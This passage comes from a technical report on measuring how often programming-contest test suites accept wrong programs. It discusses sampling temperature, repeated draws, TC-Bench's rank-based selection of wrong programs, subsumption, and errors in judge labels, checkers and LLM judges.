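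These shares aren't quite false-positive rates, because some accepted mutants aren't wrong. Two of the researchers read 517 accepted mutants from temperature 0 and judged that 20% behaved exactly like the original. The totals also exclude mutants with invalid syntax, which became more common at temperature 1. Excluding them affects the share accepted more than the temperature does. Counting the 2,894 invalid mutants at temperature 0 as wrong programs would lower that share from 47.0% to 32.8%.

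*Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Simulink-Stateflow Mutant Generation* (2026) points the same way. It covers 38,400 mutants of four control programs, generated by eight models at six temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1, the share of mutants that compiled fell from 73.6% to 70.0%, and a score for how hard they were to detect fell from 0.606 to 0.586. These changes are small, although the paper concludes that temperature "strongly affects" the results. The share of duplicates also changed little, from 26.3% to 25.5%. This study counts two mutants as duplicates if they behave alike. The JavaScript study compared their text, so some of the extra variety it found may be different code for the same mistake.

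Both studies asked models to insert errors, which differs from failing to solve a problem. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) had ChatGPT write whole methods at temperatures from 0 to 2. The share that compiled but failed the tests stayed between 12% and 14.7%. The study did not check the passing methods in any other way, so we don't know how many of them were wrong.

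Liu and colleagues came close to a direct answer in their EvalPlus study. For most of their models, they sampled 200 programs per HumanEval problem at each of four temperatures (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), or 131,200 programs per model. They ran both the original tests and their own much larger set, which could be used to identify wrong programs that the original tests accepted. However, they reported only the best score and the temperature that produced it. For one model, CodeGen-2B, the best temperature when drawing ten programs changed from 0.8 to 0.2 under the larger set. This could mean that the original tests accepted a larger share of its wrong programs at 0.8, or that the two scores were close. Liu and colleagues call for more research on the question, and since they released the programs, someone could calculate the acceptance rate at each temperature without sampling new ones.

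HumanEval's functions are short and its problems mostly have no time limits, so contest problems need their own experiment. It would use the same current model, prompt and problems throughout and change only the temperature, with and without top-p. An online judge would label every program. The results would include the false-positive rate at each temperature and separate counts of programs that don't compile, fail the example tests or run too slowly. To reliably distinguish a false-positive rate of 10% from 8%, the experiment would need about 3,200 independent wrong programs at each temperature, or somewhat fewer if it compares temperatures problem by problem.

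### The two temperatures in HardTests

He and colleagues drew 32 programs at a time at temperature 1 in their reinforcement learning runs, compared with 0.7 for the pool. Top-p was the same, but the training runs also limited each choice to the 20 most likely tokens. As in the loop example, programs drawn in training could contain errors that the settings for the pool had ruled out.

The mutation studies suggest that the temperature gap alone would change the rate only a little, perhaps lowering it. The change of model is probably a bigger concern, given how much the rate varied between the three models in the pool.

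### Why ten programs count as about two

The 3,200 programs in the proposed experiment have to be independent, but ten programs written by one model for the same problem are not independent. If the test suite accepts one wrong program from those ten, it is more likely to accept the other wrong ones, because they may contain the same mistake or the suite may be weak on that problem.

The calculation is the same as the earlier one for ten similar models. Statisticians call its divisor the *design effect*. For *m* programs per problem and a correlation ρ between their results, it is

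**Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ**

With ten wrong programs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The ten programs therefore carry as much information as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent programs. A hundred would carry as much as about 1.98, so drawing more programs for the same problem soon adds very little information.

Adding problems is better than drawing more programs per problem. The table gives the margin of error for a false-positive rate of 10% under three ways of collecting 1,000 wrong programs, all at the same correlation.

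| Problems | Wrong programs per problem | Equivalent independent programs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 182 | ±4.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | ±2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±1.9 points |

The 0.5 is only an illustration, but the SAGA results of Ma and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the correlation. The misses in those results were concentrated on certain problems, and the beta-binomial, a standard model for clustered data, fits them with a correlation of about 0.17. Ten programs for the same problem would then give about as much information as four independent ones. The correlation is probably higher for repeated attempts by one model, because the wrong submissions in that study came from many different people.

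Raising the temperature should reduce the correlation that comes from repeated mistakes, but not the correlation that comes from a problem's tests missing most errors. At temperature 0, nearly all the mutants in the JavaScript experiment were the same, so five runs gave little more information than one. At temperature 1, nearly all the mutants were different, but q's tests still accepted 88% of its mutants.

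### Drawing until something passes

Drawing more programs makes the estimate of the false-positive rate more precise without biasing it. But the share of apparently solved problems whose accepted program is wrong can grow with the number of draws.

In an invented example with 100 problems, each program drawn for 50 of them has a 20% chance of being correct and a 0.2% chance of being wrong but accepted by the suite. The model can't solve the other 50, but each program drawn for them has a 0.01% chance of being wrong but accepted. A problem counts as solved if the suite accepts at least one program, and a researcher then checks one randomly chosen accepted program for each solved problem.

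| Draws per problem | Problems counted as solved | Checked programs that are wrong | Wrong share | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44.8 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 54.8 | 5.3 | 10% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 81.6 | 32.1 | 39% | 0.12% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 50.5 | 50% | 0.12% |

The suite rejects 99.88% of wrong programs however many programs are drawn. But drawing 10,000 programs instead of 1,000 raises the number of problems counted as solved by about 27, all because the suite accepted wrong programs.

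The number of programs drawn affects the comparison of datasets by Li and colleagues, who drew a million programs per problem for CodeContests, 10,000 for APPS and 200 for HumanEval. They point out that fewer draws and easier problems both tend to lower the share of wrong programs among those accepted. APPS and HumanEval had fewer draws and easier problems, but their share of wrong programs was still higher. The gap would probably have been wider if all three datasets had been given the same number of draws.

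*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines systems that keep sampling until a program passes the tests, in the hope that a weak model with many attempts can match a strong one. More attempts at a problem make it more likely that some program passes, but they don't make the passing program more likely to be correct. If using a wrong program does harm, it is eventually better to stop sampling, and the paper found that the best number of attempts was often below ten.

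But a larger budget doesn't always make the problem worse, because it also gives the model more chances to write a correct program. Liu and colleagues' HumanEval scores show both effects. For one draw, the table gives the share of accepted programs that fail the larger set of tests. For 10 and 100 draws, it gives the relative drop in the number of problems solved when the larger set replaces the original tests.

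| Model | 1 draw | 10 draws | 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 6% | 15% | 17% |
| StableLM-7B | 4% | 17% | 25% |

For the two stronger models, the loss shrinks with more draws, since by the hundredth attempt they have usually written a correct program as well. For the two weaker ones it grows, because they have written only wrong programs for many of the extra problems they appear to solve. Several other weak models show no clear trend. Each score uses whichever temperature worked best, usually 0.2 for one draw and 0.8 for a hundred, so the columns differ in temperature as well as number of draws. The exception is ChatGPT, which Liu and colleagues sampled only at 0.8.

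## Repeated and easily caught errors in the pool

Generating more programs adds wrong programs to a pool faster than it adds new kinds of error. Many wrong programs repeat a mistake already in the pool or fail most tests. Almost any suite rejects those that fail most tests, so a low false-positive rate on an unfiltered pool may only mean that the errors were easy to catch.

In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 programs per CodeContests problem from each of five Qwen2.5-Coder models. The first ten tests for each problem rejected 90% to 97% of the programs, and different random selections of tests worked about equally well. They conclude that wrong model-written programs tend to fail broadly, not just on particular edge cases. Faulty tests may exaggerate this pattern, since many CodeContests tests also reject correct programs.

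For the model with 3 billion parameters, the paper reports a "false positive rate" of 51.2% for ten random tests. This must be the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because the tests couldn't have rejected 90% of the pool if they had accepted half of all wrong programs. As defined in this report, the false-positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which was at most about 5%. Ten random tests can therefore have a low false-positive rate even though about half the programs they accept are wrong.

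Human submissions are often easy to catch as well. Yang, Kuang and colleagues collected 200 wrong submissions for each of 500 Codeforces problems (*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, 2025). One test input per problem from the best of 19 models, Qwen3-32B, caught 50.8% of the submissions, and 20 inputs caught 95.7%. But 20 inputs from the weakest model caught only 65.3%, so an unfiltered pool can still separate good suites from bad ones.

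Easy errors and repeated errors affect a comparison differently. Suppose suite A accepts 10 of 100 wrong programs and suite B accepts 30. Adding 900 wrong programs with easy errors that both suites reject lowers their false-positive rates from 10% and 30% to 1% and 3%. Both suites now look very good, but B still accepts three times as many wrong programs as A.

Repeats can change the ranking. If the original pool instead gains 25 copies of a mistake that A misses and B catches, A accepts 35 wrong programs and B still accepts 30. Repeats can also make a suite look worse than it is, as in the coding-agent experiment by Ron and colleagues, where most of the false positives shared one mistake.

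### How TC-Bench selects wrong programs

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat this problem most fully in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* They built TC-Bench, a benchmark for test-generation methods, from human submissions to programming contests. Their method for selecting programs uses only which tests each program passes and fails (its failure signature), so it would work equally well on model-written programs.

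They write 1 for a failed test and 0 for a passed one. The signatures for a problem then form a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each official test. The selection has four steps:

1. **Drop problems with a test that every wrong program fails.** A suite with one similar test would reject the whole pool. This removes about 5% of problems.
2. **Drop programs that fail more than 80% of the tests.** Most of these pass only the public examples. The paper puts the loss at 13% of programs.
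3. **Compute the rank of the matrix.** The rank is the largest number of rows of which none is a combination of the others, where a combination can add, subtract or multiply rows by constants. Luo and colleagues treat it as the number of independent error patterns, and drop problems with a rank below five.
4. **Choose a varied basis.** A basis is a set of independent rows as large as the rank, and a matrix usually has many. The method looks for one whose programs fail tests that overlap as little as possible.

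Luo and colleagues measure the overlap between two programs with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of tests that both programs fail divided by the number that at least one of them fails. Checking every basis would take too long, so the search starts from a random one and swaps programs in and out as long as the average similarity falls. It then restarts from other random bases and keeps the basis with the lowest average similarity.

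The rank *R* also means that a suite needs at most *R* official tests to reject every program in the matrix. One can pick *R* tests whose columns combine to give all the others. A program that passes those tests has zeros in their columns, and therefore zeros everywhere.

The team started with 282,458 C++ submissions that gave wrong answers, leaving out programs that were too slow or crashed. The filters cut these to 33,846, and the search then cut them to 13,400. The 5% and 13% explain only a small part of the first drop, and merging identical signatures might explain much of the rest. After further cleaning, TC-Bench has 9,347 wrong programs for 877 problems, or about 11 per problem.

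### A selection by hand

Here is a small invented matrix with four programs and three tests.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No test has a 1 in every row, so the problem stays. Program C fails the most tests, but two of three is under 80%, so all four programs stay too.

Row C is the sum of rows A and B, but rows A, B and D are independent, so the rank is three. (TC-Bench would drop this problem because its rank is below five.) There are three possible bases:

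- A, B and D have no failed tests in common, so their average similarity is 0.
- A, C and D include one overlapping pair. A and C share one failed test out of two, a similarity of 1/2. The average over the three pairs is 1/6.
- B, C and D also have an average of 1/6, because B and C overlap in the same way.

The method keeps A, B and D and drops C. It would do the same if 500 programs had C's signature and each of the other signatures belonged to a single program.

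### From nearly 100% to just over 50%

Luo and colleagues tested the effect of selection on 100 problems, with tests written by Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode. With LiveCodeBench's method, in which the model writes generators for random and edge-case inputs, the same tests rejected nearly 100% of the full set of wrong programs but just over 50% of the selected set, so the false-positive rate rose from almost zero to almost half.

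They also tried two simpler ways of choosing programs. Twenty random programs per problem gave scores close to those of the full set. Five programs per problem, chosen from those that pass at least 60% of the tests, gave much lower scores, but five is too few for problems whose rank is close to 30.

The best result on the whole benchmark came from the researchers' version of the HardTests method with Claude Sonnet 4, which rejected 63.0% of the wrong programs. With GPT-4o, the model used to build the HardTests dataset, the method rejected 50.6% and accepted 49.4%. The HardTests suites accepted 14.4% of wrong human submissions, a figure inferred earlier. Selection is only one possible reason for the gap. The problems also differ, and the researchers discarded more than half of the tests that GPT-4o wrote for TC-Bench because they were invalid.

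A score near 100% on the full set correctly measures the share of those submissions that the tests reject, although Luo and colleagues call such scores inflated. A random sample should also score about the same as the set it came from, yet they criticize random sampling because 20 random programs do so. A random sample of 20 is the better choice for estimating how often the tests accept wrong programs.

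The selected set can't provide that estimate, because a mistake that one contestant made counts as much as one that hundreds made. A suite's score on the set also depends on how many submissions the team collected, since a larger collection contains more of the rare signatures. The score measures how many different kinds of failure the suite can detect, which is useful for comparing test-generation methods and for judging how well a suite might work if the mix of errors changes.

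### Do independent signatures mean different mistakes?

Luo and colleagues illustrate their method with a problem called Sliding Window. The task is to find the smallest and largest numbers in every window of *k* consecutive numbers in a list of up to a million. The method reduces 96 wrong programs to eight.

Four of the eight reserve too little memory. One makes its queue too short and another makes its input array too short. The other two use nearly the same lookup table, with 18 levels in one program and 19 in the other, when the problem needs 20. These two programs contain the same mistake, but they count as two independent patterns because they fail different sets of tests.

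Different mistakes can also share a signature. The paper shows five programs that all fail tests 4, 7, 8 and 9, and attributes the failures to one root cause, which is that the programs don't correctly remove numbers from the queue. But two of them compare a new number with the wrong end of the queue, while the other three make a mistake when discarding numbers that have left the window, by using a wrong offset, checking the wrong end or looking in the wrong array.

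Adding signatures isn't the same as combining mistakes either. The signature of those five programs can be formed from the basis only by adding three signatures. These belong to a program that resets its queue inside a loop, one whose input array is too short, and one whose lookup table is too small. But the one program of the five that the paper prints in full has large enough arrays and no lookup table.

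So the rank counts independent patterns of failure on the official tests, and these match mistakes in reasoning only loosely. That matters less for measuring a suite, because tests detect mistakes only through a program's behavior. It can be right to count one mistake twice, as with the two lookup-table programs, because a suite can catch one program and miss the other. Exposing the 18-level table takes a window of at least 262,144 numbers, and exposing the 19-level table takes at least 524,288. In the researchers' trial, 40 tests from Claude Sonnet 4 missed both of these programs and caught the other six.

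### Another criterion from mutation testing

Mutation testing has a similar problem. *Freeing Testers from Polluting Test Objectives* (2017) describes a large study by Papadakis and colleagues, which found that redundant mutants inflate the scores. It also describes work by Kurtz and colleagues, which found that some ways of choosing mutants performed poorly once redundant ones were no longer counted.

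The usual remedy in mutation testing is *subsumption*. One wrong program subsumes another if every test that rejects the first also rejects the second, which means the second adds nothing to the pool. *Cerebro* (2021), which tries to predict the mutants worth keeping, describes them as the smallest set for which any test suite that rejects them all also rejects every other mutant.

Selection by rank gives no such guarantee. Suppose program A fails tests 1 and 2, B fails tests 3 and 4, C fails tests 1 and 3, and D fails tests 2 and 4. The signatures of A and B have the same sum as those of C and D, so the rank is three and the method drops one program. If it drops D, a suite of tests 1 and 3 rejects A, B and C but accepts D. Whichever program it drops, some pair of tests rejects the other three and accepts that one. Subsumption would keep all four programs, because none subsumes another.

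Subsumption can also keep fewer programs. It would keep only four of the eight for Sliding Window, because any official test that rejects one of those four also rejects at least one of the others, and together the four cover all eight. Luo and colleagues want some of this redundancy because it gives partial credit to a method whose inputs are fairly large but below the maximum size.

Both criteria depend on the tests used to build the matrix. *Cerebro* notes that nobody can identify the subsuming mutants with certainty, because that would require knowing how each mutant behaves on every possible input. Programs that look redundant on the official tests may behave differently on the inputs that a new suite adds.

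### Four rates from one pool

The remedies can give very different rates for the same suite. Take an invented pool of 1,000 wrong programs for one problem:

- 900 fail the public examples and nearly every other test. They have three signatures, and the suite rejects them all.
- 90 contain one of two common mistakes, each with its own signature. The suite rejects these too.
- 10 contain rarer errors, with five signatures and two programs for each. The suite accepts both programs for four of the five signatures.

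If the seven signatures outside the largest group are independent, the rates are:

| Programs counted | Number | Accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong programs | 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% |
| Those that pass the public examples | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| One per signature | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Selected as in TC-Bench | 7 | 4 | 57% |

The 0.8% is the right figure for estimating how often wrong programs will earn a reward, if the pool resembles the programs in training.

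The 8% applies when people run the public examples first and discard the programs that fail. If the suite includes those examples, the raw rate is this rate multiplied by the share of wrong programs that pass them, here 8% × 10% = 0.8%. The 4.8% that Xie and colleagues measured on CF-fresh is also filtered this way. If one in ten wrong programs passed the examples, and the suites included those examples, the raw rate would be 0.48%.

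The 40% is the share of known failure patterns that the suite misses. Instead of keeping one program per signature, an evaluator can keep them all and divide each program's weight by the number of programs that share its signature. This gives the average result over every possible choice of representatives, so it doesn't depend on which ones are chosen.

Removing programs with identical text has a smaller effect, because programs with different text can contain the same mistake. Orlanski and colleagues standardise the programs' layout, merge those that are then identical, and count each result as many times as the program occurred. This saves computing time without changing the raw rate.

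The 57% figure takes the least work to measure, because it needs only seven programs, and it gives the most weight to rare errors. It is also the least stable for a single problem, because one more accepted program would raise it by 14 points.

Reporting both the raw rate and the rate after selection serves both uses. *Assessing and Improving the Mutation Testing Practice of PIT* (2016) does this for mutants, giving results on the full set and on a set without redundant mutants. A team could also publish the number of programs with each signature and how many of them the suite accepted. Readers could then calculate the raw rate or either of the signature-based rates.

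### Filtered pools of model-written programs

Three of the model-written pools described earlier (CF-fresh, USACO-Judge and the one from the software-diversity study) use simpler filters based on example tests, official scores or failure on every input.

Nogueira and colleagues also filtered by problem, avoiding those that nearly every program solves or nearly every program fails. Because the original tests were too weak to show how programs differ, they first added inputs by *fuzzing*, which means mutating existing inputs and keeping those that make a reference program run new parts of its code. They continued until each problem had at least 20 tests. The chosen problems are more informative as a result, but a problem can still have many wrong programs with the same signature.

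TC-Bench's method could work on the AtCoder part of the HardTests pool, where official tests can supply complete signatures. The Codeforces part is harder because a Codeforces verdict identifies only the first test a program fails, so a team would need another set of tests to build the matrix. Yang and colleagues use the position of the first failed test to grade how hard an error is to catch, but acknowledge that it doesn't identify the type of mistake. The HardTests pool also has only 30 programs per problem, some of them correct, so many problems might not reach the five independent signatures that TC-Bench requires.

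## Errors and gaps in the labels

The rates so far depend on every label being correct, but a labelling oracle can label a wrong program correct or a correct program wrong. The first error is harder to rule out, because a program can pass any number of tests and still be wrong, whereas one failure on a legal input proves that it is wrong.

### How wrong labels change the rate

Suppose a pool has 1,000 wrong programs and the suite accepts 100 of them, so its true false-positive rate is 10%. If the oracle mislabels 30 of the 1,000 as correct, those 30 drop out of the count of wrong programs, and the measured rate depends on how many of them the suite accepts.

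| Programs the suite accepts, of the 30 the oracle misses | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 70/970 = 7.2% |
| 3 (10%, as for the other wrong programs) | 97/970 = 10.0% |
| None | 100/970 = 10.3% |

Let *f* be the true rate, *o* the share of wrong programs that the oracle labels correct, and *b* the share that both the oracle and the suite accept. Then

**Measured rate = (f − b)/(1 − o)**

The bias disappears if the suite and the oracle miss programs independently, as in the middle row. The top row is usually closer to the truth, because both tend to miss bugs that show up on very few inputs. If the suite wrongly accepted only the 30 programs that the oracle also misses, its true rate would be 3% and its measured rate would be zero.

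The extreme case is a suite that serves as its own oracle. Every program it accepts counts as correct by definition, so its measured false-positive rate is zero however weak its tests are. The same is true of any suite that contains all of the oracle's tests. If such a suite rejects a wrong program that the oracle accepted, the rejection is scored as an error because the program is labelled correct. Xie and colleagues point out that the method behind one dataset, CodeContests-O, also treats such rejections as errors, and changes any generated test that rejects a program the judge accepted.

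Labeling correct programs as wrong usually raises the measured rate. Suppose the suite accepts 100 of the pool's 1,000 wrong programs, a rate of 10%. The pool also has 1,000 correct programs, and the oracle labels 20 of them wrong although the suite accepts them. Those 20 count as false positives, so the measured rate is 120/1,020, or 11.8%.

The size of this error depends on the mix of correct and wrong programs. In the next table, the true rate is always 10%. The oracle labels 2% of the correct programs as wrong, and the suite accepts all of these mislabeled programs.

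| Wrong programs | Correct programs | Correct programs labelled wrong | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 200 | 4 | 10.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 11.8% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 36 | 23.7% |

Label errors make the false-positive rate depend on how many correct programs are in the pool, so a suite can appear to get worse just because the source model has improved. This effect probably doesn't explain why HardTests accepted 54 of GPT-4o's wrong AtCoder programs and only 10 of the 7B model's, since the oracle would have had to reject about one in eight of GPT-4o's correct programs to create that gap.

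### What official tests miss

An online judge's verdict is usually the best label available, but it is only as good as the official tests behind it.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Who Judges the Judge*, examined 541,552 solutions that had passed the platform's tests for 939 problems. Using extra tests, they found wrong solutions for 43.4% of the problems, and 3,440 bugs overall. Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Codehacks*, explain that the solutions were AtCoder submissions from the CodeContests dataset and that the extra tests were random.

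The 43.4% is a share of problems, which had an average of 577 solutions each. If each bug belongs to a different solution, only about 0.6% of the solutions were wrong, or about eight per affected problem. In a pool with ten programs per problem, far fewer than 43.4% of the problems would have such a program.

The official tests looked thorough by the usual measures. They had run every line of code in 88.2% of the wrong solutions, and had also taken every branch in 78.9%. So an oracle can run all of a program's code and still miss its bug.

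The newer AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues used tests aimed at likely mistakes. Five coding agents each wrote tests for 106 problems after seeing only the problem statement and one accepted solution. The audit counted a program as wrong if it crashed on a legal input or if its answer differed from the majority answer of eight accepted human programs. One agent, OpenAI's Codex, found the 589 wrong programs mentioned earlier. Together, the five agents found at least 906 wrong programs among the 20,375 accepted ones, or 4.4%. No single agent found more than two-thirds of these, which suggests that a sixth agent would find more.

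The audit had to remove a large number of false alarms:

- Another 1,094 programs failed only on inputs that broke the rules of the problem.
- For Codex, the researchers withdrew 125 findings because a larger sample of accepted programs sided with the flagged program against the eight references. All but two of these concerned one problem.
- Rounding differences caused 15 more false alarms for Codex, and 24 across the five agents.

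One of the researchers then checked 203 of the 906 findings by hand and overturned none. They calculate that at most about 1.9% of the findings are mistaken.

A third study, *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar result for the Universal Online Judge, where users can "hack" an accepted program by finding an input that breaks it. Given many attempts, the best language models found errors in more than 5% of full-score submissions to about 30 problems. A label from such a site also depends on when it was recorded, because a program can count as correct for years until someone breaks it.

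Some bugs are almost impossible to catch with tests written in advance. A *rolling hash* turns a string into a number so that programs can compare strings quickly, but two different strings can have the same number. *CodeHacker*, which writes tests to break particular programs, constructed such pairs for the roughly 0.4% of submissions where this attack applied, and the attack succeeded every time. Official tests written before a submission are unlikely to contain a pair that defeats that program's hash. These programs are wrong by a strict definition, though they would almost never fail on ordinary inputs.

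The wrong programs make up 2.9% of the accepted ones for Codex and 4.4% for all five agents. The *o* in the formula is instead a share of all wrong programs, so it also depends on how many programs the oracle rejects. Suppose 2.9% of the programs that an oracle accepts are wrong, and every program it rejects really is wrong:

- If it accepts 200 of a weak model's 1,000 programs, it has missed about 6 of 806 wrong programs, or 0.7%.
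- If it accepts 800 of a strong model's 1,000 programs, it has missed about 23 of 223, or 10.4%.

Suppose a test suite accepts 10 of the strong model's 200 programs that the oracle rejected. Its measured false-positive rate is 5%. Its true rate is 14.8% if it also accepts all 23 wrong programs that the oracle missed, and 4.5% if it rejects them all. Official tests may therefore be good enough for a pool from a weak model but leave much more uncertainty for a strong one. The audit covered human submissions and ignored slow programs, so the figures for model-written programs could be higher or lower.

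### Time limits and machines

Whether a program is too slow depends on the machine. A program that takes 2.3 seconds on the judge exceeds a two-second limit, but it might take 1.6 seconds on a researcher's faster computer. The suite would then accept it, which counts as a false positive even if the suite contains the same large inputs as the official tests. On a slower computer, the suite would reject some correct programs. This mainly affects programs close to the limit, because the brute-force programs described earlier are so slow that hardware makes no difference.

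HardTests labelled its AtCoder programs by running the official tests on the researchers' own computer, which can also produce wrong labels. If that computer was faster than AtCoder's, a program too slow for AtCoder could pass the official tests and be labelled correct. If the HardTests test suite also accepted the program, the error would not be counted.

A program's verdict can change when the same tests are rerun. Xie and colleagues reran the official tests on 26,682 programs that AtCoder had rejected and that gave a wrong answer or crashed on at least one suite in their study. Of these, 154 (0.6%) passed all the official tests. The true number of changed verdicts may be higher, because the 26,682 exclude programs that didn't give a wrong answer or crash on any suite.

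Differences between compilers can also cause wrong labels. Codeforces compiles C++ on Windows, where the integer type `long` has 32 bits, while on most Linux machines it has 64. A program that stores a large sum in a `long` can therefore overflow on the judge but give the right answer on a researcher's Linux machine. *CodeHacker* avoided this by copying the Codeforces compilers and settings.

Two of the 2026 studies tried to avoid unreliable timing. Xie and colleagues left timeouts out of their bug counts because they couldn't know whether the problem's author meant a slow accepted program to pass. This removes a source of false alarms, but the resulting rate covers only some of the errors a suite has to catch. Deng and colleagues reran every program in USACO-Judge and kept only those that received the same score again. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but the filter may have removed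 programs with running times close to the limit.

### Output checkers

An oracle also needs the right output checker. If it compares outputs as strings, it labels some correct programs wrong, such as the division program that prints ten decimal places. When a suite with a proper checker accepts that program, the result is wrongly counted as a false positive. A checker that is too lenient labels some wrong programs correct.

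Existing checkers accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. *CodeHacker* repaired the CodeContests+ checkers on 1,000 problems that need a checker and left the tests unchanged. With the repaired checkers, the false-positive rate fell from 17.9% to 16.0% and recall rose from 95.5% to 96.6%.

Official tests don't always come with checkers. The USA Computing Olympiad publishes its tests and solutions but no checkers, so Deng et al. had experienced programmers write them for the six of their 39 problems that have several valid outputs. He et al. don't mention a checker when they describe their AtCoder labelling. They report that the division program passes the official tests, so they presumably used something more lenient than string comparison. If they used the checkers from HardTests, any mistakes in those checkers would affect both the oracle and the suite, which would make HardTests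 look better than it is.

*CodeHacker* also compared several suites on 2,000 problems, using only valid inputs and, where needed, the repaired checkers. The programs were C++ submissions from the CodeContests+ data.

| Suite | False-positive rate, ordinary problems | Recall, ordinary problems | False-positive rate, special-checker problems | Recall, special-checker problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
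| CodeContests | 23.7% | 99.0% | 22.3% | 84.7% |
| HardTests | 20.8% | 98.3% | 24.6% | 86.6% |
| TACO | 16.3% | 96.5% | 14.5% | 82.7% |
| CodeContests+ | 14.3% | 96.0% | 16.0% | 96.6% |

This helps answer the earlier question of how much of TACO's advantage over HardTests on human submissions came from mistaken rejections. On the ordinary problems here, TACO's recall is only 1.9 points lower than that of HardTests, and the earlier correction would explain less than a tenth of the gap in false-positive rates. TACO therefore does seem better at catching wrong programs in this collection.

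### A stronger test suite as the oracle

When no official tests are available, researchers often use a larger or better suite to find the wrong programs that a weaker one accepts. The stronger suite still misses some bugs, and it can reject correct programs if it has invalid inputs or wrong expected outputs.

If the stronger suite contains all the tests of the weaker one, the weaker suite also accepts every wrong program that the stronger one misses (the top row of the first table). Comparing the two suites therefore understates the false-positive rate, unless the stronger suite also rejects correct programs.

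*CodeHacker* added its own tests to an existing benchmark and reported how far each model's score fell. If we take the added tests as the oracle, these scores give the original tests' false-positive rate for each model. "No reasoning" means the researchers turned off the model's step-by-step thinking.

| Model | Original score | Score with added tests | Wrong share of accepted programs | Original tests' false-positive rate |
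|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2.0% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 2.7% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 61.9% | 59.7% | 3.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | 51.0% | 47.5% | 6.9% | 6.7% |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores. The original tests accept a larger share of the wrong programs by the three strongest models, as HardTests did with GPT-4o's. The weakest model loses the most points, but that doesn't necessarily mean the tests are worst at judging weak models. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, and the differences are modest.

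These rates are probably too low. On human submissions, the suite with *CodeHacker*'s tests had a false-positive rate of 3.7% on ordinary problems and 4.0% on special-checker ones. If the added tests still miss 4% of wrong programs, DeepSeek V3.2's 9.2% becomes about 12.8%. The false-positive rates on human submissions could also be too low, because *CodeHacker* wrote its tests to break programs from the same collection.

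Adding those tests also lowered recall from 96.0% to 95.9% on ordinary problems. The paper argues that the newly rejected programs are wrong and that the official labels are mistaken. That may be right, given the AtCoder audit, but the paper's main check doesn't establish it. In that check, experts inspected 600 of the new tests and found that all were valid and made their target programs fail, but the official judge had already rejected those programs. The drop in recall comes from programs the judge had accepted.

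CF-fresh, the Codeforces pool that Xie and colleagues built, has a related gap because it omits any wrong program that every suite under comparison accepted. Of the 596 model-written programs that passed the example tests, the pool includes only the 63 that at least one suite rejected. Xie and colleagues therefore say that the results rank the suites but don't give absolute rates.

Suppose another 20 of the 596 are wrong. The agent's suites missed three of the 63 known wrong programs. If they also missed these 20, their false-positive rate would be 23/83, or 28%, instead of 4.8%. The best competing method, CodeContests+, missed about 12 and would go from 19% to 39% if it missed the same 20. The ranking would stay the same, but the CodeContests+ rate would be 1.4 times the agent's instead of four times.

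### Human readers

A person who reads a program can notice a bug that no existing test triggers. But readers usually see programs that have already passed the tests, so they have to find the bugs that the tests missed. Each bug they overlook lowers the measured share of wrong programs. Reading is also slow, so the samples are small, and it gives only a rough idea of running time.

Small samples make it hard to tell whether programmers who read the code miss errors. In the debugging benchmark described earlier, programmers found no errors in 100 passing patches, while LeetCode's judge rejected 1.85% of another sample. If 1.85% of passing patches are wrong, a sample of 100 would still have about a 16% chance of containing no wrong ones, so the two results don't show that the programmers missed any.

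Readers can avoid labeling correct programs as wrong by using that label only when they have an input on which the program fails. Anyone can then run the program on that input and confirm the failure.

### Language models as judges

A language model can judge far more programs than a person can, and USACO-Judge measures how often such verdicts are right. Claude Opus 4.8, without running any code, was right on 94.8% of the programs for easier problems and 82.4% of those for harder ones. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which could run code, was right on only 65.3% of the harder set. That is slightly below the 66.7% a judge would get by rejecting every program, since two-thirds of them are wrong.

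Deng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen, called Arbiter, specifically to judge programs. In one experiment on the harder problems, it accepted 76.7% of the correct programs, and 77.8% of the programs it accepted were correct. It therefore rejected about 23% of the correct programs and, since there were two wrong programs for every correct one, accepted about 11% of the wrong ones.

This judge makes too many errors to measure a good test suite accurately. In a pool of 1,000 wrong and 1,000 correct programs, a suite might accept 10% of the wrong ones and 95% of the correct ones. If this judge labelled the pool and its errors were unrelated to the suite's, the measured false-positive rate would be about 28%, and most of the apparent false positives would be correct programs.

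Arbiter also tries to write an input that breaks each program it rejects, and it succeeded for 79.4% of the wrong programs on the harder problems. A team could count a program as wrong only if Arbiter finds such an input. This would prevent nearly all mistaken rejections, but it would leave about a fifth of the wrong programs on those problems unlabeled, and these may be the ones a test suite is most likely to miss.

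Xu and colleagues found that even the strongest models, with one attempt each, failed to find the error in more than half of a set of submissions that users had already shown to be wrong. With more attempts and much more computation, the success rate rose above 90%.

### Agreement among programs

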